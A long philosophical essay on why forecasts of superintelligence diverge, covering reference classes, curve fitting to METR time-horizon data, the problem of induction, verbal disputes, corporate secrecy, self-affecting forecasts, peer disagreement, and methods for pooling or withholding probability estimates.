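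The conjectures have the best data but, in Davidson's view, the least relevance. For the class he finds most relevant, he lists eleven successes of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. AI research is now 70 years old, so by that standard it isn't late. But the list leaves out fields that never succeeded. Davidson tries to correct for this, though nobody knows how many failures are missing. His reviewers suggested more classes, including age-old ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon. These ambitions looked hopeless for most of history, but people landed on the moon in 1969.

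Default scepticism also depends on the choice of reference class. No five-year period has ever contained a transformation as large as the one Williams describes. Counting every such period since the beginning of farming gives about 2,000 failures, but counting only those in which computers could rival experts at difficult work gives very few. The rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence doesn't specify which count to use in deciding whether a claim is extraordinary.

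Starting probabilities are still useful because the reasonable choices give a limited range of results. For AGI within ten years, most of those above give between 1 and 10 percent, and the figure for superintelligence should be lower because it is harder to achieve. A forecaster who gives a 50 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028 is therefore relying almost entirely on evidence about AI itself. An estimate of one in a million would also need special evidence, because none of these comparisons gives a probability nearly that low.

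### Do breakthroughs cluster?

Another possible reference class is other times of rapid progress only. The philosopher Richard Chappell defended this choice in January 2026, in an exchange under his post *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*. The post claims that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 percent chance of superintelligence within five years.

A commenter who works as an AI researcher replied that there are so many possible decades that the starting probability for any one of them is far below 1 percent. Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade when progress has already been surprising and a fair number of experts think further progress could lead to it. It would be odd for it to arrive before any such signs, or centuries after them.

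The researcher's counterexample was Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could do. Progress in computing must have seemed very fast to her, but the first general-purpose electronic computer came about a hundred years later. Chappell accepted the example but denied that it weakened his case. He argued that Lovelace could rightly have thought her time more likely than most to see continued rapid progress, while being 99 percent sure that progress would soon stall.

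He then proposed imagining a list, made at the end of history, of the hundred greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. He thinks it would be incredible to deny that the present belongs on it. If superintelligence follows directly from one of those periods, and each is equally likely to be the one, the present has a 1 percent chance of leading to it, or 2 percent if the list has fifty periods. The researcher gets a much lower number mainly by dividing by all possible decades instead of only the promising ones.

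Chappell is more convincing on this point. Large inventions usually have visible precursors, as gliders came before powered aircraft, so a decade with precursors deserves more probability than one without. How much more is unclear, because he chose the figure of a hundred himself and nobody knows how many more promising periods there will be. Herbert Simon also made his failed prediction during a time of visible progress. Another commenter, who agreed with Chappell, admitted having no real evidence that AGI was fewer than twenty jumps away, counting jumps as large as the recent ones.

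By the end, the researcher thought everything depended on whether current technology is relevant to superintelligence at all, and believed it isn't, because the models can't work out which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently. The researcher also said that AI's only major innovation in ten years was the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and that nearly everything since had been incremental improvement and larger scale. Ten months later, improvement of that kind had produced a model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. This weakens the suggestion that big advances require a new design, but it doesn't address the models' inability to learn efficiently, which even Patel considers a serious weakness.

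## Why the same evidence supports different forecasts

Chappell and the researcher who argued with him knew about the same models and the same history, yet one put the chance of superintelligence within five years above 1 percent and the other put it below. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, thinks people in a related dispute, over whether superintelligence threatens human survival, disagree mainly because they sincerely start from different assumptions. He finds it too glib to say that they believe whatever suits their careers, because many of those who worry have given up fortunes to work on safety, and those who don't worry may want to get rich but want even more to stay alive.

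Self-interest may explain somewhat more of the disagreement over dates, because an early date can attract investors. But differing assumptions also matter, and the evidence leaves room for them in several places. Better data or clearer definitions could close some of these gaps, but others will remain at least until superintelligence arrives.

### Many curves fit the same record

Suppose that AI's time horizons are heading for a ceiling, *K*. The standard curve for growth that levels off is the logistic curve:

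*x*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*rt*))

When the logistic curve is far below its ceiling, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost identical to the exponential *K*e^(*rt*). When the logistic curve reaches a level *x*, the matching exponential is at *x* / (1 − *x*/*K*). The table compares the two curves, assuming that both initially double every 3.6 months, the recent pace in METR's data.

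| Growth that levels off | Matching exponential | Months after reaching a tenth of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10*K* | 0.11*K* | 0 |
| 0.25*K* | 0.33*K* | 6 |
| 0.50*K* | 1.00*K* | 11 |
| 0.90*K* | 9.00*K* | 23 |

A growth curve with a ceiling differs from one without by about 10 percent when it reaches a tenth of that ceiling. In May 2026, METR's best estimate of the leading model's time horizon was 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, which is too wide to reveal a gap that small. A trend heading for a ceiling of 160 hours would therefore have looked the same as one with no ceiling, but within a year the trend with no ceiling would be twice as high.

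Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. On their curve, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and then began to slow. The curve fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because they minimised the error in hours while METR fits the logarithm of the hours. They concluded that the data alone could not rule out either shape, and they still considered continued exponential growth plausible.

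Later data counted heavily against that curve. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling when it is steepest. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's steepest point with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, so if the curve passes near GPT-5, its ceiling is below five hours. By May 2026 even the low end of METR's interval was well above five hours. But the same data are compatible with a logistic curve that has a ceiling of 500 hours.

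Ge and colleagues also offered a model in which AI's ability is the product of two technologies, basic training and reasoning. Each levels off, but the product keeps looking exponential if a new technology takes off as the last one fades. If this model is right, anyone who extends METR's trend line is assuming that the next breakthrough will come in time. That assumption has held for the past decade, but it may not keep holding.

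David Hume raised the general problem in 1739, when he asked what justifies people in expecting the future to resemble the past. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* presents Hume's argument as a dilemma. Pure logic can't justify the expectation, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience can't justify it either, because every argument from experience already relies on that expectation.

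Even someone who sets Hume's doubt aside has to decide *which* past pattern will continue. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, first published in the 1950s, Goodman (1983) wrote that "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," and he illustrated the problem with an invented word, "grue". In his definition, reproduced in *Goodman's original definition of grue*, the word applies to things examined before a time *t* if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. If it is now time *t*, every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue. Both patterns have held equally well, but if the first continues, the next emerald examined will be green, and if the second continues, it will be blue.

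Goodman thought that people rightly predict green because of how they have described and predicted the world in the past, and "green" has a very long history of use in successful predictions. "Time horizon" dates only from 2025, and Nguyen and Fithian have shown that steady growth in hours need not mean steady growth in difficulty. Forecasters therefore have to choose whether to extend the trend in hours or in difficulty, without much experience of extending either.

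More data will rule out low ceilings but leave higher ones possible. Knowing what would cause a ceiling, such as a shortage of chips or of tasks whose results a computer can check, would probably help more than another dozen points on the chart.

### Premises that the tests do not check

Anyone who forecasts superintelligence in 2028 from METR's chart has to assume that time horizons will keep growing, that some particular horizon is enough to replace human researchers, and that superintelligence will soon follow. Future measurements will show whether time horizons keep growing, but scores on software tests can't show whether the other two assumptions are right.

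A less obvious premise is that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, cites the computer scientist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that it is easier to make a computer play checkers like an expert than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Advanced mathematics impresses people more than loading a dishwasher because far fewer of them can do it, but the number of people who can do a task reveals little about how hard it is for a machine.

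An example with invented numbers shows how much a premise like this can matter. Anna and Ben both give superintelligence a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2031, and then learn of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anna thinks an AI that can help find such a proof has most of the abilities it needs for other work. She would have given the proof a 60 percent chance of appearing by now if superintelligence will arrive by 2031, and a 10 percent chance if it won't. Ben thinks mathematics is a special case because a computer can check the answers, so he would have said 60 and 50 percent. Anna should now raise her forecast to 60 percent, and Ben should raise his to 23 percent. Neither has miscalculated, and another proof of the same kind would move their forecasts further apart.

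People can also read the history of science in opposite ways. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that researchers often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. Some people conclude that discoveries depend on the surrounding culture being ready for them, so a datacentre full of geniuses might not speed science up much. Others could point out that Newton and Leibniz were both extraordinarily clever, and conclude that cleverness is the limiting factor once the time is right.

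Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years but readily allows that it could take 10 to 20, according to a summary of an interview with him by Tom Reed. The largest uncertainty is whether models will remain much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at tasks that require judgment. Irving thinks people give this possible bottleneck too much weight.

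Settling these disagreements would take a different kind of data from the usual test scores. Researchers could train a model only on checkable work and then have people judge whether its decisions about staffing or research had improved. If the decisions had improved, Ben would have to change his view substantially. Researchers can test the premise about what follows automated research only by waiting to see what happens.

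### Banning the word

Some disagreements about superintelligence are only about what to call things. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, a 2011 paper, gives a method for finding them:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two people still disagree about, where agreeing on it would settle at least part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute isn't wholly verbal. If there isn't, it probably is.

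If two people argue about whether Pluto is a planet, they may have nothing left to disagree about once they stop using the word "planet". But people who argue about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he used a knife on his ex-wife. The method doesn't work for words so basic that no others can express the disagreement, perhaps including "good", but "superintelligence" is hardly that basic.

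Suppose AI helps prove the Riemann hypothesis, and two friends disagree about whether it has become superintelligent. They may still agree that the model did mathematics few people could do, that experts guided it and that it couldn't run a hospital, in which case they disagree only about what "superintelligent" means.

People who agree on the facts about a model may also disagree about whether to call it "general". One person calls it generally intelligent because it can prove theorems, write code and draft letters, while another refuses because it can't learn a new job as a person would. If they disagree about whether training a model on mathematics will make it better at managing people, agreeing on a definition of "general" won't settle the question. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* addresses a similar question and denies that skill in one field is a reason to expect skill in others.

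Kokotajlo and Erdil would still disagree if they stopped using the terms "superintelligence" and "intelligence explosion", because they have different views about how far better software can improve AI when the stock of chips is fixed. Chalmers stresses that whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal or substantive depends on who is arguing and what they already agree on. A few confused exchanges are therefore not enough to dismiss the whole debate about timelines as semantics.

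Chalmers suggests replacing a word with numbered versions when people define it differently. Here, superintelligence-1 is Bostrom's version, which covers only cognitive performance. Superintelligence-2 is Nielsen's, which also requires the ability to act in the physical world. Superintelligence-3 is the version in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which requires AI to surpass humans substantially in all capacities, including economic and military ones. If good robots take ten years longer than good software, the same person could expect superintelligence-1 in 2030 and superintelligence-2 in 2040. Two people who both expect this could still announce dates ten years apart because they define superintelligence differently.

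Better definitions can remove this obstacle without any new evidence. But the choice of definition sometimes matters. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calls on governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning. Such a law would have to define superintelligence, and companies and regulators could dispute the definition even if they agreed about everything a model could do. Chalmers makes the same point about "murder" and "marriage".

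### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Ge and colleagues could reanalyse METR's time horizons, as could Nguyen and Fithian, because METR publishes its data. Outsiders can't reanalyse METR's assessment of Anthropic because the company removed much of the evidence. People who have seen that evidence may reasonably give different probabilities from people who haven't.

Missing evidence is also hard to interpret. Suppose Anthropic would withhold its figures for experimental compute nine times out of ten if its research were speeding up dramatically, and six times out of ten if it weren't. Withholding them should then raise the odds of a dramatic speedup by half. If it were equally likely to withhold them in both cases, the odds shouldn't change. Outsiders have to guess these probabilities, so a suspicious reader and a trusting one will draw different conclusions from the same missing figures.

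But secrecy probably isn't the main reason people disagree. Christiano, on OpenAI's board, and Erdil, at Google DeepMind, both presumably know things the public doesn't, and Christiano still gives an early arrival a much higher probability than Erdil does. They may have seen different models, but access to a leading company has not been enough to make their forecasts agree.

Companies could remove much of this obstacle at any time by publishing what they know or letting outside inspectors publish it. Companies also eventually release many of their models, which would help over time, but a reader who learns in 2028 how fast research went in 2026 can't use that to forecast 2027.

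### Forecasts that change the outcome

AI forecasts may affect AI progress, unlike an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, which has no effect on the moon. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart of time horizons helped start the campaign for a slowdown, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. They presume that it also convinced many people that AI would be a good investment. The chart may therefore have encouraged both efforts to stop AI development and investment in it.

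If forecasts affect investment, more than one can be correct. For example, superintelligence might have a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2030 if most investors think it likely, but only a 10 percent chance if most think it unlikely, because they would invest far less. Either forecast would then be accurate if most investors believed it, and facts about the technology alone would not favour one over the other.

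A forecast that leads to a slowdown can turn out wrong because people believed it. A widely believed forecast of a 60 percent chance of superintelligence by a given date might frighten governments into a pause that cut the chance to 10 percent. If people believed a forecast of 10 percent instead, companies might be left free to continue, and the chance would stay at 60 percent. If governments responded more gradually, a forecast between the two might remain correct once people believed it. For example, if the chance started at 60 percent and fell by 5 points for every 10 points in the forecast that people believed, a forecast of 40 percent would be correct.

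Whether people would react by slowing down or by racing depends partly on whether they think they have a choice. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. Anyone who believes this has little reason to support a ban and good reason to want their own side to build it first.

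Forecasters can deal with part of the problem by stating their assumptions, as Christiano and the AI Futures Project do when they assume no deliberate slowdown. Suppose two people agree that the chance of superintelligence by a given date is 50 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one. If one of them thinks a slowdown is 10 percent likely and the other thinks it is 60 percent likely, their overall forecasts are 46 and 26 percent. They disagree only about what governments will decide, which can't be settled by measuring AI.

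### Scoring a forecast of a single event

In the TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He says the figure isn't precise and reflects how many of the most basic debates remain unresolved. This is an honest use of a number, but someone who took the open questions just as seriously could have said 20 percent.

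Whether superintelligence arrives by a given date wouldn't show which of two forecasters was right about its timing. Suppose one gives it a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and the other gives it 50. If it arrives by then, the result favours the second forecaster by 2.5 to 1 (50 ÷ 20), and if it doesn't, the result favours the first by 1.6 to 1 (80 ÷ 50). Because superintelligence can arrive for the first time only once, it can't provide the roughly 15 independent questions, with forecasts this far apart, needed to separate the two with odds of about 20 to 1.

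These probabilities still mean something. Someone who gives superintelligence a 20 percent chance should turn down an even bet on it that someone who gives it 50 percent would consider fair, and the two may make different career plans. A single outcome can also be strong evidence against a very confident forecast. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, that would favor a forecast of 50 percent over one of 1 percent by 50 to 1. But for moderate probabilities, the outcome would not settle whether 20 or 50 percent had been the better estimate.

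Hastings-Woodhouse expects the main question to be settled fairly soon. Companies can't keep increasing their computing power at the present rate for much longer, since a $1 trillion cluster of chips is probably close to the limit of what the American economy could support. Many people therefore think AGI will come either before 2030 or much later. Irving is less comfortable with waiting, because he doubts that the fundamental disagreements will be resolved before it is "too late to change course". These views are compatible, since an answer could come soon and still come too late. Irving's warning depends on superintelligence being dangerous, which can't be inferred from its arrival date alone.

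### What argument alone can establish

Philosophers can make progress on some of these questions without forecasting anything. They can ask whether the idea of superintelligence is coherent and examine the reasons for thinking it impossible. Bensinger and colleagues, for example, argue that human ability is not a ceiling. They point out that AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the strongest. This argument is partly empirical, and Go is only one game, but it is a fair answer to anyone who thinks machines must stop at our level.

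Philosophers can also work out what would follow if superintelligence came. Nielsen starts by assuming it exists and argues that the basic danger is the power it would give people, whether or not it escapes control, because it would make destructive technologies easier to discover and build. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists and made chemical weapons in the 1990s, but its attacks killed far fewer people than it had hoped. A similar group with a superintelligence might need much less expertise. Nielsen accepts that superintelligence may be many decades away, but says his concerns would still apply whenever it arrived.

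Logic can also show that a set of forecasts is inconsistent. If every superintelligence would also count as an AGI, nobody should give superintelligence by 2030 a higher probability than AGI by 2030.

No argument of this kind can establish when superintelligence will arrive. Hume's point about matters of fact applies, since there is no contradiction in superintelligence arriving in 2027, in 2127 or never. Someone in 1800 could have watched birds and concluded that a heavy machine could fly, but thinking more about birds would not have told them it would happen in 1903. They would have needed to know how quickly engines would become light and powerful enough. Likewise, a philosopher who names a date for superintelligence has to rely on facts about chips, research and companies, on which philosophers have no special authority.

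### Whether this is special to AI

One could object that all forecasts face these obstacles. Hume's problem applies to predicting tomorrow's sunrise, every election happens only once, and many organisations keep secrets. If these were good reasons not to forecast superintelligence, they would be good reasons not to forecast anything.

The objection succeeds against anyone who relies on Hume alone, since people who trust the sun to rise can't dismiss METR's trend merely because the future might not resemble the past. The other obstacles vary widely in strength, as a comparison with an American presidential election shows.

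| Obstacle | Presidential election | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend | Forecasters can check polls against many past results | The main trend goes back to 2019 and any ceiling is unknown |
| Linking premises | Polls ask people how they will vote | Tests measure tasks far from the final milestone |
| Definitions | The law says who wins | Definitions differ |
| Secrecy | Parties have private polls, but anyone can survey voters | Companies control access to their strongest models |
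| Effect of the forecast | May change turnout a little | May bring a pause or a race |
| Single event | Hundreds of broadly similar races to score | No earlier case |

Election forecasters can often use one kind of evidence to correct another. If polls overstate a party's support, forecasters can use past results to estimate by how much. Superintelligence has never arrived before, so its forecasters can't check whether high test scores are a sign that it is near. This makes the obstacles worse together than separately.

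Some AI questions are easier to forecast than others. Someone forecasting next year's METR time horizon has a defined quantity, a record of similar forecasts and a result that will arrive within months. There is no agreed way to measure superintelligence, and a forecaster may wait decades for a result. It is therefore consistent to extend METR's trend by a year but not to superintelligence.

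## What to believe when the experts disagree

Nobody can test a forecast of superintelligence against earlier cases, and much of the evidence is technical or secret. An outsider, such as a philosopher who follows the debate but doesn't build AI, therefore has to rely partly on the judgment of people who disagree with each other. Philosophers have written a good deal about how equally capable people should respond when they disagree, and how a novice can choose between experts.

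### When equals disagree

Suppose two friends often eat out and split the bill in their heads. When they have disagreed in the past, each has been right about half the time. Tonight one calculates that each owes $43, and the other gets $45. Christensen (2007) argues in *Epistemology of Disagreement* that both should now be roughly equally confident in the two answers. He thinks the same reasoning applies when judgment is involved. If two meteorologists with equally good records study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55 and 45 percent, each should move toward the other's estimate.

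Elga (2007) defends a similar position, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* with an example about horse races. Two friends who think they are equally good judges keep disagreeing about which horse won. If one of them could reasonably be 70 percent confident of being right each time, then after enough disagreements that friend could conclude that the other was the worse judge without checking any results, which Elga finds absurd.

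Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, takes the opposite side. He argues that once someone has examined the evidence thoroughly, an equal's disagreement alone need not weaken their belief. If the evidence supports their conclusion and the other person has misread it, keeping the belief may be the only reasonable response. But the person who misread the evidence feels just as sure of having read it correctly.

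Christensen answers that people should judge who is more likely to have made a mistake without relying on the reasoning in dispute. They can still dismiss some answers. If the friend had announced $450 each, more than the whole bill, the other diner could ignore it, because comparing a share with the total is a much more reliable check than mental arithmetic. No check that reliable rules out a forecast of superintelligence in 2027, although some people treat it like the $450 answer. The historical starting probabilities are low but not zero, and the forecasters who expect an early date know about them.

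Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. Able philosophers reject it, so someone who accepts it seems to have a reason to become less sure of it.

### Whether the parties are equals

Kelly calls two people "epistemic peers" on a question if they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments, and equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. Few people in the debate over timelines are equally familiar with the evidence, because some have inside access to AI companies and others don't.

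Elga gives another reason to think that equals are rare. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Even setting aside her reasoning about abortion, Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as equally likely to be right about abortion. Kokotajlo and Narayanan similarly disagree about what test scores show, how much one technology can resemble another and where the bottlenecks are, so each can doubt the other's judgment on dates without dismissing the other's intelligence. *Disagreement* (2012) also argues that good peers are rare.

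Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people can't go on disagreeing if they start from the same prior probabilities, update them correctly and have common knowledge of each other's opinions. Forecasters of superintelligence don't meet the first condition. Kelly points out that sharing prior probabilities amounts to agreeing in advance about what any piece of evidence would show, and the forecasters don't agree about that. Some think AI's success in mathematics is strong evidence about its future in other fields, while others think it is very weak evidence.

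Outsiders mostly can't use these excuses for standing firm. Someone with no settled view on chips or bottlenecks can't cite one as a reason to trust Kokotajlo or Narayanan less. Kelly's defence of keeping one's belief applies to people who have examined the evidence thoroughly, which outsiders can't do while companies withhold so much of it.

### Choosing whom to trust

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their interests, and their track records. The table applies some of these to four groups in the debate.

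| Group | Best placed to judge | Interests and likely biases | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Unreleased models and the pace of research | Investment, share sales and regulation | Leaders slightly too optimistic about test results |
| Academic AI researchers | Methods and their limits | Research funding and the standing of their own approach | Far too slow on mathematics |
| Independent forecasters | Weighing mixed evidence | Reputations tied to published dates | Superforecasters too slow; *AI 2027* somewhat too fast |
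| Economists | How technology spreads and affects output | Attachment to past patterns of growth | Slow economic effects so far fit those patterns |

Novices have trouble judging experts' arguments directly. Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if the novice can't tell whether it is true. The claim that small experiments predict how a large model will behave is an example. The novice can still notice whether one side answers objections that the other doesn't. Goldman treats this as a real but inconclusive sign of expertise, and warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice at debating. Kokotajlo and Erdil both had answers to each other's main points, so the test doesn't favour either of them much.

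Counting heads is risky because experts influence one another. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis *H*, and then expert Y agrees. Goldman shows that Y's agreement multiplies the odds of *H* by

P(Y agrees | X is right) / P(Y agrees | X is wrong).

A second forecaster's agreement adds no evidence if he was equally likely to agree whether the first was right or wrong. Suppose an outsider gives superintelligence a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2031. She then hears one forecaster predict that it will, and thinks he was three times as likely to predict this if it is true as if it is false. Her probability rises to 43 percent. If a second, equally reliable forecaster working independently agreed, it would rise to 69 percent. If the second forecaster only repeated the first one's prediction, it would stay at 43 percent. If he relied on the same report as the first but checked it, and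 was 90 percent likely to agree if the first was right and 60 percent likely if the first was wrong, it would rise to 53 percent.

The forecasters who changed their predicted dates after METR's report on Anthropic fall into this middle case. They relied on one document, but not blindly, since Tadepalli first endorsed most of it and then changed his mind. Agreement among sceptics should similarly count for less where they all rely on the comparison with electricity.

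Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. It might fail when a follower is good at choosing whom to follow, because the choice is then some evidence that the leader is reliable. Christiano's opinion of METR's work could therefore be worth something even if he had no other evidence about Anthropic.

Credentials don't help much, because no institution certifies people in forecasting superintelligence. In the comments under *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, one reader argued that non-experts should defer to climate scientists, 97 percent or more of whom agree that humans are warming the planet, but that clever people who have thought hard about something, such as those who expect AGI soon, are not automatically an expert community. Another commenter replied that the worried include leading AI researchers such as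 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and that well-known sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus often give rough timelines of only about 20 years. Their views seem a good reason to take AGI within a few decades seriously, but much weaker support for superintelligence within five years.

As evidence that interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may fund studies of more promising drugs, so bias need not explain the whole gap, but a reader would be unwise to ignore the possibility. The same is true when a chief executive predicts superintelligence while selling shares. Goldman worries more about biases shared by a whole field, because they make its members' agreement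 misleading too. AI safety organisations, for instance, find it easier to raise money if the danger seems close.

According to Goldman, track records may be the best evidence a novice can get, because claims that only experts can assess at first later become easy for anyone to check. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. Forecasts about AI in 2025 and 2026 can now be checked, and people who expected fast progress on tests were more accurate, but forecasts of superintelligence can't be checked yet.

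*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 paper, proposes giving up on Goldman's problem because attempts to solve it won't reliably leave a novice with a better justified judgment. That is probably right about choosing a single winner in this debate, since the people with the best access to the evidence have the strongest financial interests, and those with the weakest interests can't see the models. An outsider therefore has no good reason to adopt any one group's confidence as her own.

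### Halfway between 50 percent and 2 percent

Splitting the difference seems natural when an outsider can't choose between two experts, but methods that treat the experts equally can give very different answers. Suppose one expert gives superintelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2031 and the other gives it 2 percent. The simple average is 26 percent. Another method is to convert the forecasts to odds, 1 to 1 and 1 to 49, and take their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. That gives odds of 1 to 7, or 12.5 percent, less than half the simple average.

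| The two forecasts | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 35% | 33% |
| 50% and 2% | 26% | 12.5% |
| 50% and 0.1% | 25% | 3.1% |
| 50% and one in a million | 25% | 0.1% |

The choice between a simple average and the geometric mean hardly matters for Erdil's and Kokotajlo's estimates of an early explosion, which are close to those in the first row. It matters a great deal when one expert is nearly certain. A simple average can't take the outsider's estimate below 25 percent, however sure the sceptic is, but the geometric mean can bring it almost to zero. An outsider who uses the geometric mean therefore needs to know whether "one in a million" is a considered estimate or a way of saying "no".

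The geometric mean of the odds has one clear advantage: it gives the same result whether forecasts are combined before or after they are updated on new evidence. Suppose both experts agree that a new result is four times as likely if superintelligence is coming by 2031 as if it is not. Their forecasts of 50 and 2 percent rise to 80 and 7.5 percent, which average 44 percent. But an outsider who averaged the original forecasts to 26 percent and then applied the same evidence would reach 58 percent. With the geometric mean, she gets 36 percent in either order.

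Elga argues that people in a disagreement should give themselves the same probability of being right that they would have given before thinking the question through, conditional on the circumstances of the disagreement. He doesn't tell them to average their answers. His rule works for a restaurant bill, where one of two answers is correct, but how to apply it to probabilities of 50 and 2 percent is less clear. *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (Jehle and Fitelson 2009) examines several difficulties in making the view precise. Anyone who announces a compromise forecast should therefore say how they calculated it.

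### Three ways of not taking sides

An outsider who doesn't want a compromise number could suspend judgment, use a range of probabilities instead of one, or use a single, very wide probability distribution. These positions can sound alike, but they commit her to different things.

Suspending judgment is more than lacking a belief, since a person who has never heard of superintelligence has no belief about when it will arrive but hasn't suspended judgment. Friedman argues in *Suspended judgment* (2013) that suspension is, or at least involves, an attitude of its own. She develops this view in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* (2024), where she closely connects the attitude with inquiry. On that account, someone who suspends judgment about whether superintelligence will arrive by 2031 still has the question open. Someone who says "nobody knows" and plans to ignore next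 year's evidence has lost interest in the question rather than suspended judgment. Masny (2020) criticises Friedman's account, but agrees that suspending judgment seems somehow at odds with having beliefs on the matter. Masny finds it hard to say exactly how.

Suspending judgment gives little guidance on what to do, because it doesn't involve assigning a probability. Two people could both suspend judgment about whether superintelligence will arrive by 2031, yet one might accept a bet at 4 to 1 that the other would refuse.

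A range of probabilities, or imprecise credence, gives more guidance. Our outsider might say that her probability is somewhere from 2 to 50 percent, without treating any number in between as her best estimate. James Joyce defended this approach in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010). Suppose we know nothing about a coin's bias. If we spread our belief evenly over every possible bias, we are committed to a probability of exactly 17/101 that 100 tosses will give fewer than 17 heads, which is a very specific opinion to hold when we know nothing about the coin.

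Elga objected in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that imprecise credences give bad guidance about action. His argument is easy to adapt. Someone offers the outsider two bets, one after the other, and tells her about both in advance:

- Bet A pays her $90 if superintelligence arrives by 2031 and costs her $10 if it doesn't.
- Bet B costs her $85 if superintelligence arrives by 2031 and pays her $15 if it doesn't.

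If she takes both bets, she gains $5 whatever happens. Bet A is worth taking if her probability is above 10 percent, and bet B if it is below 15 percent, so anyone with a single probability will take at least one. But if her probability is a range from 2 to 50 percent, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other. A common rule for imprecise credences lets her refuse both bets and pass up a certain $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would refuse both, and that the rules that forbid doing so have other problems.

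Defenders can reply that she should choose a plan for both bets together, in which case taking both is clearly better than taking neither. That handles this example quite well, though decisions about superintelligence rarely come in such pairs. Ranges can also be slow to shrink. If she learns of the result that is four times as likely when superintelligence is near, her range widens from 2–50 percent to 7.5–80 percent, even though the new evidence is good.

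The third option is a single distribution with a very wide spread. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview, Ord argues for "broad timelines" and lists throwing away the error bars among the common mistakes. His own forecast still implies definite odds. Interpolating between his 10 percent point in 2029 and his median of 2038 gives roughly a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by the end of 2031, so he should accept a bet on it at 5 to 1 but refuse one at 3 to 1.

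An outsider who spreads her probability widely still has to choose how to spread it, and that choice can greatly change her forecast. Suppose she is sure that superintelligence will take between 1 and 100 years, but has no idea when in that period it will arrive. If she spreads her probability evenly over the years, she gives about a 4 percent chance to the next five. If she spreads it evenly over proportional increases in the wait, so that 1 to 10 years is as likely as 10 to 100, she gives 35 percent. The second estimate is nearly nine times the first, though both methods seem to express complete ignorance about the timing.

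Some people say both that nobody can know when superintelligence will come and that it certainly isn't coming soon. These views can be consistent. A geologist may have no idea in which decade the next great earthquake will strike a city and still be confident that it won't strike tomorrow. Similarly, someone could decline to choose between 2050 and 2150 and still be confident that superintelligence won't arrive by 2031. But that forecast needs reasons against an early date, such as a bottleneck that would take more than five years to remove. The claim that nobody can know isn't such a reason, because it counts against confidence that superintelligence isn't near as much as against confidence that it is.

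Someone who has suspended judgment about whether superintelligence will arrive by 2031 can't also believe that it won't. Estimating the probability at 2 to 50 percent is inconsistent with confidently denying that it will arrive by then. A range of 0.1 to 2 percent is consistent with confident denial, but someone who gives that range has taken a side, even without naming an exact number.

### Philosophers who leave the date open

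Several philosophers write about advanced AI without saying when it will arrive, for different reasons. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (Lederman, 2025), Harvey Lederman of the University of Texas at Austin describes his dread that AI will one day do all human work. He says he doesn't know "any more than the next person" where the technology is headed or how fast. His argument doesn't depend on a date because he asks what people would lose if machines did everything better, and the answer would be much the same in two years or two hundred. Later in the essay he does worry about speed, because he thinks a century of change in five years would be much harder for people of working age to bear than for their grandchildren.

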